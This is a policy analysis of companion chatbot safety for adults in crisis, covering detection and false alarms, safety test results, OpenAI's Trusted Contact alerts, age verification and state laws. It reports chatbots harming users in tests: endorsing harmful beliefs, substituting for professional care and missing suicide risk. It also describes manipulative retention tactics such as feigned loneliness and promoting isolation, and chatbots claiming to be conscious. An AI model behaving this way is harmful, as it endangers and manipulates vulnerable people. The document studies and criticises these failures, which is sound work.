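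A service is safer when one safeguard can make up for another's failure. In 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them because it did not wait for the classifier to flag a risk.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector will produce many false alarms if few users are in crisis. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are in crisis, in line with OpenAI's estimate of the share who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The error rates in this table are assumed, not measured from any operator's system.

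| | 1% of other users wrongly flagged | 0.1% of other users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correctly flagged (90%) | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Missed | 150 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 12% | About 57% |

In the first column, catching every person in crisis would raise the share of correct flags only from 12% to 13%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more, because 998,500 people who are not in crisis could set one off.

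Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations from Ash without knowing which ones a language model had flagged. The clinicians found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were right. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of the 594 other conversations, slightly below the rate in the table's first column. A larger share of its flags were right than in that column because 1% of the Ash conversations involved a real risk. With the same error rates and only 0.15% of users in crisis, about 15% of its flags would be right. Six cases are too few to show that the model would flag every user at risk.

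An operator's response to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Sending police to the homes of 9,985 people flagged by mistake would be indefensible, but showing them a helpline number would do little harm, though some will find it annoying or hurtful.

Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. If they dismissed 95% of the false alarms in the first column and kept 90% of the correct flags, they would pass on 1,215 real cases and about 500 false alarms, so 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But they would dismiss 135 people in crisis, in addition to the 150 the detector had missed.

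Reviewing flagged conversations from all users would take thousands of staff. With 800 million weekly users, the detector in the first column would produce about nine million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, the operator would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. With the better detector, it would still need about 3,900. An operator with a small team has to limit review to the most alarming conversations or to users who have signed up.

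### What the companies' own tests measure

OpenAI used an automated system to judge replies in more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its earlier GPT-5 model scored 77%, and the October 2025 update scored 91%. The conversations were deliberately hard, so the 91% score doesn't mean that 9% of everyday replies to suicidal users were bad.

OpenAI wrote the guides that define a good response, with advice from outside clinicians, and used language models to grade the replies. Clinicians also compared replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But across the mental health topics they reviewed, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Two people answering at random would agree half the time. A score of 91% therefore measures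 how well the model follows OpenAI's guides, and good clinicians could dispute many of the individual marks.

Newer models have not always done better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users press the chatbot over a long conversation about self-harm. Replies broke OpenAI's safety policy 3.3% of the time with GPT-5.5 Instant, the version from June 2026, and 9.9% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for paying users in August. OpenAI ran the simulation without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and it saw no rise in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. The company released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

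A model can also improve in one area while getting worse in another. In tests of the voice models that OpenAI released in July 2026, the main model's score rose from 0.89 to 0.96 for self-harm but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when danger emerges from the context rather than from an explicit request. The overview gives no separate figure for self-harm.

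A buyer or regulator who sees only single-message test scores can miss large differences in how models handle longer conversations. In late 2025, Anthropic's newest models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed a clear risk. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, scored 97% on single messages but only 56% on longer conversations.

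Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. This test is useful for companion chatbots because a user in crisis may already have had months of unhelpful conversation.

### What outside tests show

Results also depend on who writes the test questions. Stamatis and colleagues, some of whom work for Ash's maker, gave several models four published safety tests. GPT-5.2 scored close to 100% on two of them, but on another it produced potentially harmful content in 29% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm. The older GPT-5 did so in 12% of its replies and Ash in 0.4%. An operator could quote only the test on which its product did best.

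Independent tests give some support to the better results. In a review focused on teenagers, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of tests with fictional teenagers, reports that chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements, but that some studies still found serious failures to detect risk. Adults also hint at distress, so chatbots probably miss signs of risk in adults too.

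Dedicated companion apps appear to be much worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, run by researchers from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. A language model played six people in crisis, four of them adults, who were thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and planning it in the other half. Another language model marked each harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as endorsing a harmful belief or offering to take the place of professional care.

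| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two safest chatbots did something harmful in nearly half of their conversations, though usually fewer than five times. The companion apps differed most from the general-purpose chatbots in referral to crisis help, where their coverage was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

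The companion apps became more dangerous as the risk of suicide rose. Replika averaged six harmful behaviours per conversation when the person was thinking about suicide and 18 when they were planning it. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk 62–88% of the time at the lower level of risk, but only 17–28% of the time at the higher level. The worst result was for an elderly widow planning suicide who talked to the "Bully Cheerleader", and a rule that kept minors off these apps would not protect her.

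Recognising danger didn't by itself make a chatbot safe. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations but had about as many harmful conversations as the companion apps. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that telling a model about the risk is not enough.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Six experts, most of them from outside clinical practice, checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, but a single language model applied them to the conversations. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in the companion apps when the person was planning suicide. The simulated people also used Singaporean English and other local languages, which may have confused some chatbots more than others. These problems could easily change the order of neighbouring rows, but they are unlikely to explain the gap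 between 85% and 10%.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that all ten general-purpose assistants it examined had a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the 15 companion chatbots did. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a test of 29 chatbot apps in a simulated suicidal crisis. None gave an adequate response, and one of the most common failures was not providing an emergency contact. Adding a correct local helpline number is the most basic improvement and one of the cheapest.

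### An alert to someone the user trusts

On May 7, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature for adults that goes beyond helpline numbers by involving someone they know. A user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If ChatGPT's monitoring later detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests how the user could contact them first. Trained staff then aim to review the conversation within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short alert.

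The alert says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no transcript or details from the chat. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that staff will not review a conversation for this purpose unless the user has received the warning. The feature works only on personal accounts, not business or university ones. OpenAI says it is not an emergency service.

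For the man with the papers, this could be much better than a phone number, because he wouldn't have to make a call and his sister would know to ring him. But he would have had to name her beforehand, and many people at risk probably won't name anyone. Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025) recalls its writer's own suicide note to her parents, written when she was 25, which said, "I kept this to myself on purpose." Many of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were reluctant to worry anyone, and some had nobody to name.

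Low enrolment would sharply limit the benefit. If 5% of adults signed up, and people in crisis were as likely to do so as anyone else, only 75 of the 1,500 people in the earlier example would have a contact. The detector would catch about 68 of them, and mistakes by reviewers could lower that number. Operators could raise enrolment by offering the feature when people open an account, and therapists could suggest it to patients while they are well. The feature still wouldn't help a user whose delusions are growing but who never mentions suicide.

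An alert can also go to the wrong person. A controlling husband might insist that his wife name him, then use the alert to restrict her or to claim in a custody dispute that she is an unfit parent. A contact who was safe when the user chose them might not be safe a year later. Users can change or remove their contact at any time, but someone in crisis may not think of it. Operators could reduce this danger by asking users privately every few months whether the contact is still right, and by asking again before an alert goes out, though asking at that point would also let a suicidal person stop the alert.

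Some people may stop confiding in the chatbot. NDTV notes that users may see the alerts as a breach of a space where they felt safe. This could reduce the benefit of the alerts. If one in ten people in crisis stopped mentioning it, the detector in the earlier example would find 1,215 of them instead of 1,350, and the other 135 would also miss any help a careful reply might have given. People who chose the feature have less reason to feel betrayed, so there is a practical argument for consent as well as a moral one.

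### What consent an adult is owed

OpenAI developed Trusted Contact from an alert system for teenagers. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive a warning when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. The alerts were previously limited to these linked accounts (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*).

The teenage version relies on parents' responsibility for their child. They can arrange a doctor's appointment or stay home that night, and they would normally expect to know about a danger to the child's life. An adult's sister or friend has no such authority and has a right to the information only if the adult permits it. The adult should therefore decide whether the service tells anyone, whom it tells and how much it shares. Trusted Contact largely meets this standard. The user should also understand that OpenAI's staff may read the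 conversation, although the contact never will.

OpenAI lets users remove the contact they chose for a crisis at any time, even during a crisis. This protects someone whose contact has become dangerous, but it also lets a suicidal person undo an arrangement he made for this situation. An operator could offer adults an optional 24-hour delay before a removal takes effect, which they would choose while they are well. Some people with recurring illness might want that.

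Contacting a third party without any consent from the user is harder to justify. A doctor who had examined the user could reasonably argue that Mill's exception for people too agitated to reflect allows it, and that a person who survives can forgive a breach of privacy later. But an operator has only the user's messages, and in the earlier example 29% of the cases would still be mistakes after human review. A police visit could seriously harm someone who was writing fiction, or who fears being taken to hospital. Operators should probably keep such contact for explicit and immediate danger that a trained person has confirmed, and tell users about the policy in advance.

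Families sometimes know about a crisis before the operator does. Anthropic has internal procedures for assessing suicide risk when a user or a third party reports a concern. Third-party reporting would let a worried wife, for example, alert the operator without seeing her husband's conversations, though the operator would have to guard against malicious reports.

### How to find out whether referral helps

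None of the tests of chatbots' crisis replies above followed users after the conversation ended. They counted appropriate replies or crisis resources, not whether users were safer as a result. In one of the three Ash conversations that Stamatis and colleagues counted as failures, the chatbot didn't provide a hotline but did calm a user who wanted to self-harm, and the user later wrote that "the urge went away". The same audit would count a conversation as a success if the chatbot gave the right number, even if the user never called it and died.

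The editorial *When Compliance Is Not Safety* similarly criticises regulation for prioritising documentation over evidence that companies' services are safe for people in real distress. A crisis protocol can satisfy a law even if nobody knows whether it works.

There is some outcome evidence on digital tools in other settings. The review of chatbots and suicide risk describes a small randomised trial of Jaspr Health, a tablet app for suicidal patients in emergency departments. Patients who used it received more of the recommended care and were less agitated than those who didn't. But they were already in hospital with staff nearby, so the trial provides little evidence about how someone at home would respond to a helpline number on a screen.

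To judge whether referring users to a helpline works, researchers would need to know how many people who saw the number called it, whether they got through, and whether they were safer in the following weeks. Helplines could provide some of this data by asking callers whether a chatbot had referred them. The most important outcomes are later suicide attempts, hospital treatment for self-harm, and deaths. Comparing people who called with people who didn't would be misleading, because those in the most danger might be the most or the least likely to call.

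A randomised trial could avoid this without withholding help from anyone. Every user in crisis would get a helpline number, and a randomly chosen half would also get extra help, such as a button that connects the call or a draft message to a friend. With users' consent, researchers would compare how many people in each group needed hospital treatment for self-harm over the next three months. If the rates were 5% and 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. False alarms would raise that number considerably, because people who were never in crisis can't benefit. ChatGPT has enough users for such a trial, but many of those in crisis might refuse to let researchers see their medical records.

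## Can services tell adults from minors, and what does it cost adults?

Services can tell most adults from most young children, but 17- and 18-year-olds look and write much alike. Only a record of their birth dates reliably separates them. An operator that doesn't ask for one has to let some minors through or treat many young adults as minors.

### How the methods work

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which users type a birth date or tick a box. It takes adults a few seconds and reveals little about them, but a 15-year-old can easily lie. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), California's proposed rules for websites would not accept self-declaration.

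Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system collects an age when someone sets up an account. Apps must then request the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law treats developers that receive the bracket as knowing the user's age range. Adults enter their age once and don't have to give each chatbot company a birth date.

But Eichen and Leong describe operating systems as collecting ages without checking them, so the age bracket is probably only as reliable as the person who entered the age. If a child borrows a parent's tablet, every app on it will treat the child as an adult. The system may still work better than asking the child, because parents often set up their children's phones. Ambrose's proposed "child flag" would also work through the device, without asking adults anything.

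A service can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced such a system for ChatGPT in January. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the birth date a user gave, and it can change, so an adult's account may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens after months on the ordinary version.

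A 19-year-old who asks for help with essays late at night could easily resemble a 16-year-old. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system mistakenly placed in the teen version. The error rate of about 12% that The Decoder reported was for minors whom the system took for adults, so it doesn't measure how often the system takes adults for minors.

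Adults whom ChatGPT wrongly classifies as minors can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona.

Checking an identity document is the most precise of these methods because the document shows a birth date. Persona also compares the photo on the document with a selfie, which makes a borrowed document harder to use. The method fails for adults who have no valid document or won't upload one.

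### How accurate facial estimation is near 18

The best public evidence on facial age estimation comes from tests by NIST, the US standards agency. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports how companies' software performed on photos from government files, with results added until August 2025. On photos taken in immigration offices, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 years for the best software to 5.9 years for the worst.

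With errors that large, a service can't let in everyone who looks 18. It can set a higher threshold, such as 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for other proof of age. The table shows the results for software from Regula, which was among the most accurate.

| True age | Software judges them 25 or over | Software judges them 28 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
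| 18 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 19 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 3.1% |

Setting the face-scan threshold at 25 keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds, but it also sends 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds to another check. Young adults therefore usually have to show a document as well.

If every age from 18 to 71 were equally common, 12.6% of adults would need another check at a threshold of 25, and 19.0% at 28. The share would probably be much higher on a companion app, because most adult users in the market data that Claypool cites were under 25.

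Error rates varied widely between software products. At the threshold of 25, the best software wrongly accepted 1.9% of 17-year-olds and the worst accepted 52%. Results also varied by sex and birthplace. Regula's software accepted 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but 0.3% of boys the same age born there.

Software also overestimates some people's ages year after year. Hanaoka and colleagues tested age-estimation software on daily self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over many years. The average error ranged from 3 years to nearly 11, depending on the software, and most estimates were too high. Software could likewise underestimate another adult's age every time a service scans them.

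Newer software is somewhat better. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the lowest rate of wrongly accepting underage people at a threshold of 25 was 1.7%. Another new product wrongly turned away 6% of women and 12.8% of men. NIST's tests don't cover disguises, make-up or other attempts to fool the camera.

### What the law requires when an operator doesn't know

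Most state laws on companion chatbots protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is under 18, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Under such a law, an adult who never mentions their age keeps the ordinary product, and so does a minor who lies convincingly about theirs. The law also gives operators some reason not to check users' ages closely.

California and New York have reversed this default. California's SB 1119 requires an operator either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the main protections for minors (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). For an app, the age bracket sent by the device will usually be enough. A website may receive no bracket, and its operator must then have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", a standard from an earlier California law on social media. Proposed rules under that earlier law would allow facial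 age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age. The state expects to finish the rules by the end of 2026.

New York's S9051B, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), reaches a similar result more awkwardly. It defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but also requires an age check before anyone gets the restricted features. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* calls this a contradiction. The drafting is confusing, but it is clear enough that someone of unknown age gets the minors' version.

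### What happens to an adult who declines

Take a 45-year-old woman in California who talks to a companion every evening. If she uses an app, she may never notice the law, because her phone will report that she is an adult. If she uses a website and refuses every check, then from July 2027 she should get the version for minors. By default it would:

- forget her earlier conversations
- send her no push notifications
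- end a session after one hour and stop for the day after two.

The companion also could not express romantic interest in her. A minor's parent can change the memory, notification and time settings, but she has no parent account, so the operator would have to know she was an adult before lifting those limits. If the operator doesn't admit minors at all, it would probably shut her out.

An operator could avoid age checks by giving everyone the minors' protections. It could still lift these default limits for people it knew to be adults, but it could not restore romance for them, so a company that sells AI girlfriends is unlikely to choose this option.

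In New York, an adult who declines an age check could also lose some protection, because the law bars the minors' version from using health or personal information from an earlier session, with no exception for safety. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks about a chocolate bar the next day. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child.

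The same problem could affect an adult who mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before. ChatGPT's safety summaries are meant to carry such warning signs into later conversations. California avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, and New York could copy that exception.

In California, operators may not sell minors' personal information or use their chats to target advertising. An adult who declined age checks, and whom the operator treated as a minor, would also get these protections until she proved her age.

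### Mistakes and refusals among a million users

To illustrate how many people these errors could affect, suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and its age check misclassifies 5% of adults and 10% of minors. These figures are invented.

| Assumed service | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Get the adult version | 855,000 | 10,000 |
| Get the minors' version | 45,000 | 90,000 |

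The check classifies most people correctly, but a third of those in the minors' version are adults. The operator could reduce the number of wrongly restricted adults, now 45,000, by letting people appeal with a document. If 80% of these adults appealed successfully, 9,000 would remain restricted. A more lenient check would also restrict fewer adults, but more than 10,000 minors would get the adult version.

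Refusals could affect more adults than errors. If the check made no mistakes but 20% of adults declined to take it, 180,000 would get the minors' version, four times as many as in the table. The 20% is a guess, and the real rate probably depends on what the service asks for. Few adults would object to their phone automatically sending their age bracket, while many might refuse to upload a passport to a romance app. Operators should therefore report both how many people abandon the check and how many it misclassifies.

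### What a check costs adults

The most obvious drawback for adults is the loss of privacy. People tell companion chatbots things they have told nobody else, and an identity document can link those conversations to a legal name. OpenAI limits this risk by keeping the documents separate from the conversations. Persona, the company that runs the checks, deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age prediction. A leak at Persona might therefore expose someone's passport but not their chats.

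Deletion within seven days may be too slow for New York, which generally requires immediate deletion. Separation doesn't make the user anonymous, because an operator may already have an email address, a payment card and months of private conversations.

ChatGPT uses software to guess users' ages from what they discuss. Where the option is available, users can stop this only by verifying their age with Persona, which is also intrusive. Adults who are content with the teen version can usually avoid Persona, but the software will still guess their age.

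New York's protection of anonymity is limited because a company can comply by offering a face scan, which avoids government identification, without ever offering an anonymous method. This matters for someone hiding from an abusive partner or someone who fears that a record of suicidal thoughts could reach an employer.

Some adults can't pass an age check. Persona requires a valid document with a photo, full name and birth date. A 19-year-old without a driving licence or passport will probably fail a face scan with a threshold of 25 and then have no document to show. A homeless person may have lost their papers, and someone with a controlling relative may not have access to theirs. These circumstances can also leave people isolated, so adults who can't pass a check may be more likely than others to rely on a chatbot for company.

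Adults may also leave for services that don't check age. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned New York's legislature that the bill could push minors towards foreign or underground companion apps, though it offered no figures and its members have a commercial interest in lighter rules. Adults could move just as easily, and those most attached to a romantic companion would have the strongest reason to.

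The harm to adults who left a service would depend on where they went. In tests by Liao and colleagues, Replika and the Character.AI characters responded far worse to people in crisis than most of the general-purpose chatbots did. Someone who left ChatGPT for a small app with no safeguards could be in more danger than before.

### How a service could learn less

Supporters of age checks reply that a service can confirm that someone is an adult without identifying them. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, James Steyer of Common Sense Media called for "strong, privacy-protective age assurance". Facial age estimation can partly meet this demand, since the software can estimate an age without keeping the photo or matching it to a name.

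A cryptographic proof could reveal even less. A typical design works like this:

1. An organisation that already knows a woman's birth date, such as a licensing office, puts a digitally signed credential on her phone.
2. The chatbot's website asks the phone to prove that she is 18 or over.
3. The phone calculates a mathematical proof that the signed birth date is early enough, without sending the date or her name.
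4. The website checks the proof against the licensing office's public key and learns only that she is an adult.

In a well-designed system, the licensing office never learns which website requested proof of age. This largely addresses the worry about linking an identity document to intimate conversations, and it works as well for an 18-year-old as for a 50-year-old. But people without identity papers can't get a credential, and a minor could borrow an older brother's phone. Users also have to trust that the system works as described, which may be hard for someone already afraid of surveillance.

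Device brackets are practical because millions of people can use them without learning anything new. The best arrangement is probably to accept a device bracket first, offer a cryptographic proof to anyone without one, and keep face scans and documents as a last resort. Operators in New York may not have time to set this up. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law takes effect on January 1, about nine weeks after the governor signed it. Many operators will probably buy whatever checks are already on sale.

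### What a perfect check would leave open

Even an age check that made no mistakes, revealed nothing else about anyone and worked for people without identity documents would not show which adults were in danger. On the service with a million users, it would give all 900,000 adults the adult version. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, in line with OpenAI's estimate for its users, that would be 1,350 people. The faulty check in the table would have left about 68 of them in the minors' version by accident.

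Better age checks therefore can't settle the main dispute, which is whether the law should restrict chatbots only for minors or also protect vulnerable adults. Engineers can reduce wrong guesses and lost privacy, which would make minors-only rules work better but do little for vulnerable adults. Those adults may even be worse off, because an operator that is certain no minors are present has less reason to be careful with everyone else.

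A minors' version could also help adults if any adult could choose it without giving a reason. A man with bipolar disorder might pick a companion that doesn't flirt or claim to be conscious, and he wouldn't have to disclose his diagnosis. He would need a delay before he could switch back, because otherwise he could undo the choice during a manic episode by proving that he is over 18.

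## What do present laws require for adult users?

Once an operator knows that a user is an adult, most American laws on companion chatbots protect that user mainly by requiring a crisis protocol and a notice that the chatbot is an AI. Rules against manipulation, romance and flattery mostly protect minors. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such laws at the start of September 2026. California and New York have since enacted further laws, mainly about minors.

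| Law | What an adult gets | What only a minor gets | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | AI notice at the start and every three hours; crisis protocol | Nothing extra | November 5, 2025 |
| California SB 243 | AI notice if a reasonable person would be misled; crisis protocol | AI notice in every case; break reminders; limits on sexual content | January 1, 2026 |
| Hawaii | AI notice; crisis protocol | Extra safeguards | Already in effect |
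| Washington HB 2225 | AI notice at the start and every three hours; no claims to be human; crisis protocol | Hourly notices; limits on sexual content and manipulation | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | AI notice; crisis protocol with further intervention | Break reminders; limits on sexual content and manipulation | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado, Georgia | AI notice; crisis protocol with escalation | Extra safeguards | 2027 |
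| Connecticut | AI notice; crisis protocol | A ban on companions that could foreseeably cause certain harms | 2027 |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | AI notice; crisis protocol | Extra safeguards | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | AI notice; crisis protocol | Nothing extra | 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | A way to complain to the attorney general, by 2028 | Limits on memory, time, romance and manipulation; safety audits | January 1, 2027, but mostly July 1 |
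| New York S9051B | Nothing new | A ban on 12 features | January 1, 2027 |

The last two rows assume that the operator has established the user's age. If it hasn't, an adult may get the minors' version.

### Notices and claims to be human

As enacted, California's SB 243 requires an operator to notify adult users that a companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. An app that calls itself an AI on every screen may never need to show a notice.

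This condition makes sense for most adults, who know they are talking to a chatbot, but it works badly for someone with dementia. The test is what a reasonable person would believe, so an operator could have no duty to notify a confused user whom the chatbot has deceived.

New York's 2025 law has no such condition. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours. A confused user would at least see the notice, but might not understand or remember it.

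Washington deals with deception more directly. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when the user asks. The rule covers users of all ages, while similar rules in several other states cover only minors, according to Tobey and colleagues.

The Washington rule could also interfere with role-play, because a chatbot playing a human detective may have to claim to be human. The law has no exception for fiction. A court might find an operator's measures reasonable if the chatbot dropped the role whenever a user sincerely asked what it was.

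A chatbot can reinforce a delusion without claiming to be human. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly believed that Gemini was his conscious wife, and Washington's rule for adults doesn't stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or in love. California's SB 1119 prohibits chatbots from claiming to be sentient or capable of emotion, but only when they talk to minors.

### Crisis protocols for every user

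SB 243's crisis protocol covers adults as well as minors. The law bars a companion chatbot from engaging with any user unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. It is not among the duties that the law limits to known minors. Operators must also publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made.

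The laws differ more in what they require when a user sees a helpline number and keeps talking about suicide. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address the risk, including a referral. Washington requires measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it, and it counts eating disorders as self-harm. Neither law specifies what an operator must do if the user ignores the number.

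Oregon's law, as published by the Oregon Legislature, requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention" for someone who continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. The law does not specify the form of intervention. The chatbot might offer to connect a call or help the user write to a friend, or trained staff might read the conversation. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, operators must explain each year how clinical practice informs what they do, so outsiders will be able to compare their approaches.

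According to JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*, the law requires operators to interrupt the conversation to deliver a referral. An abrupt interruption could upset someone in crisis, so the wording and manner matter. Oregon also lets a chatbot refer users to a youth line instead of 988 if the operator identifies them as under 25. It is unusual for a law to treat young adults differently without restricting them.

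Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of a crisis. Escalation could range from a firmer message to contact with a trained person. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules that may settle some details.

Waiting for repeated signs makes an intervention less likely to reach the wrong person. In the earlier example of a million users, only about 12% of the people flagged by the less accurate detector were in crisis. If its errors on a second message were independent of its errors on the first, about 92% of the people it flagged twice would be in crisis. The real improvement would be smaller, because a novelist whose story triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another. Waiting would also miss more people in crisis. With independent errors, the detector would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 on the first message but only 1,215 on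 both. Allowing escalation after one severe message reduces the number missed.

Few of these laws refer to clinical evidence. Tobey and colleagues name only Oregon's and Hawaii's, and Hawaii's does so indirectly, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 contains the same requirement, so it should be counted too.

Present laws address delusions much less than suicide. The crisis rules in New York, California and Washington don't mention delusions or mania. Some of the twelve laws extend their protocols to severe emotional crises or violence towards others, which could cover some people with psychosis. But a person like Allan Brooks, who allegedly came to believe over three weeks that he had found new mathematics, might never write anything that triggered a protocol.

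Several states also bar chatbots from posing as professionals. Colorado's law covers health care providers, dietitians and lawyers. At least eight further state laws specifically address mental health chatbots, starting with those in Nevada, Utah and Illinois. These rules protect adults from misplaced trust, but relabeling a chatbot doesn't improve its replies, and the Character.AI "Therapist" that did worst in the tests by Liao and colleagues might have been just as dangerous with a different label.

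### Protections that end at 18

Washington's rules on manipulation show how much an adult can lose at 18. For minors, operators must try to prevent eight techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. These include:

- pretending to feel lonely, guilty or abandoned when the user wants to leave or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family or friends
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

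The same law allows companion chatbots to use all of these practices on adults, including those who are lonely. Washington's legislature found that companion chatbots can influence the beliefs, feelings and behaviour of users in general, but it saw a greater risk for minors. The best experiments on chatbots' pleas for users to stay in a conversation, by De Freitas and colleagues, tested adults. Their evidence supports extending at least the restriction on such pleas to users of all ages.

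Oregon similarly bans simulated distress that is meant to keep a minor in the conversation, and it limits rewards designed to prolong use.

According to the text on GovBuddy, California's SB 1119 requires operators that admit minors to assess and reduce the risks to those users. Independent auditors must check compliance every two years, beginning by 2029, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many dedicated companion apps could therefore avoid an audit for years, even though they did much worse than most general-purpose chatbots in tests by Liao and colleagues.

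The assessments and audits cover only child safety, so an operator could pass them without examining how its product affects suicidal adults. An earlier version of the bill would also have imposed a general duty to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, according to the legislative history published by CalMatters (2026), but the final law omits that duty. Advocates who want a duty of care for all adults are therefore asking for more than California's legislature gave children.

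The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's list of duties towards known minors, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. On a plain reading, California would require no break reminders for minors during those six months. The crisis protocol would continue because it applies to everyone and SB 1119 leaves it in place.

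### Which limits could apply to adults

Lawmakers could copy some of the new limits into rules for adults, but others would need changes or would make little sense. The table sorts the main limits.

| Limit for minors in California or New York | How it could work for adults |
|---|---|
| No encouragement of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | A fixed rule, with room for fiction |
| No discouraging users from seeking professional help | A fixed rule |
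| No discouraging breaks or demanding money to continue the relationship | A fixed rule |
| No selling personal data from chats or using chats to target advertising | A fixed rule |
| No claims to have emotions or a personal relationship | A default that adults can change, with honest answers to sincere questions |
| No romance or sexual content | Off until an adult turns it on |
| No long-term memory, or sessions over an hour | Optional settings |
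| No personal opinions or flattery | Standards for design, not a ban on particular words |
| Parental controls and alerts to parents | Replaced by a contact whom the adult chooses |

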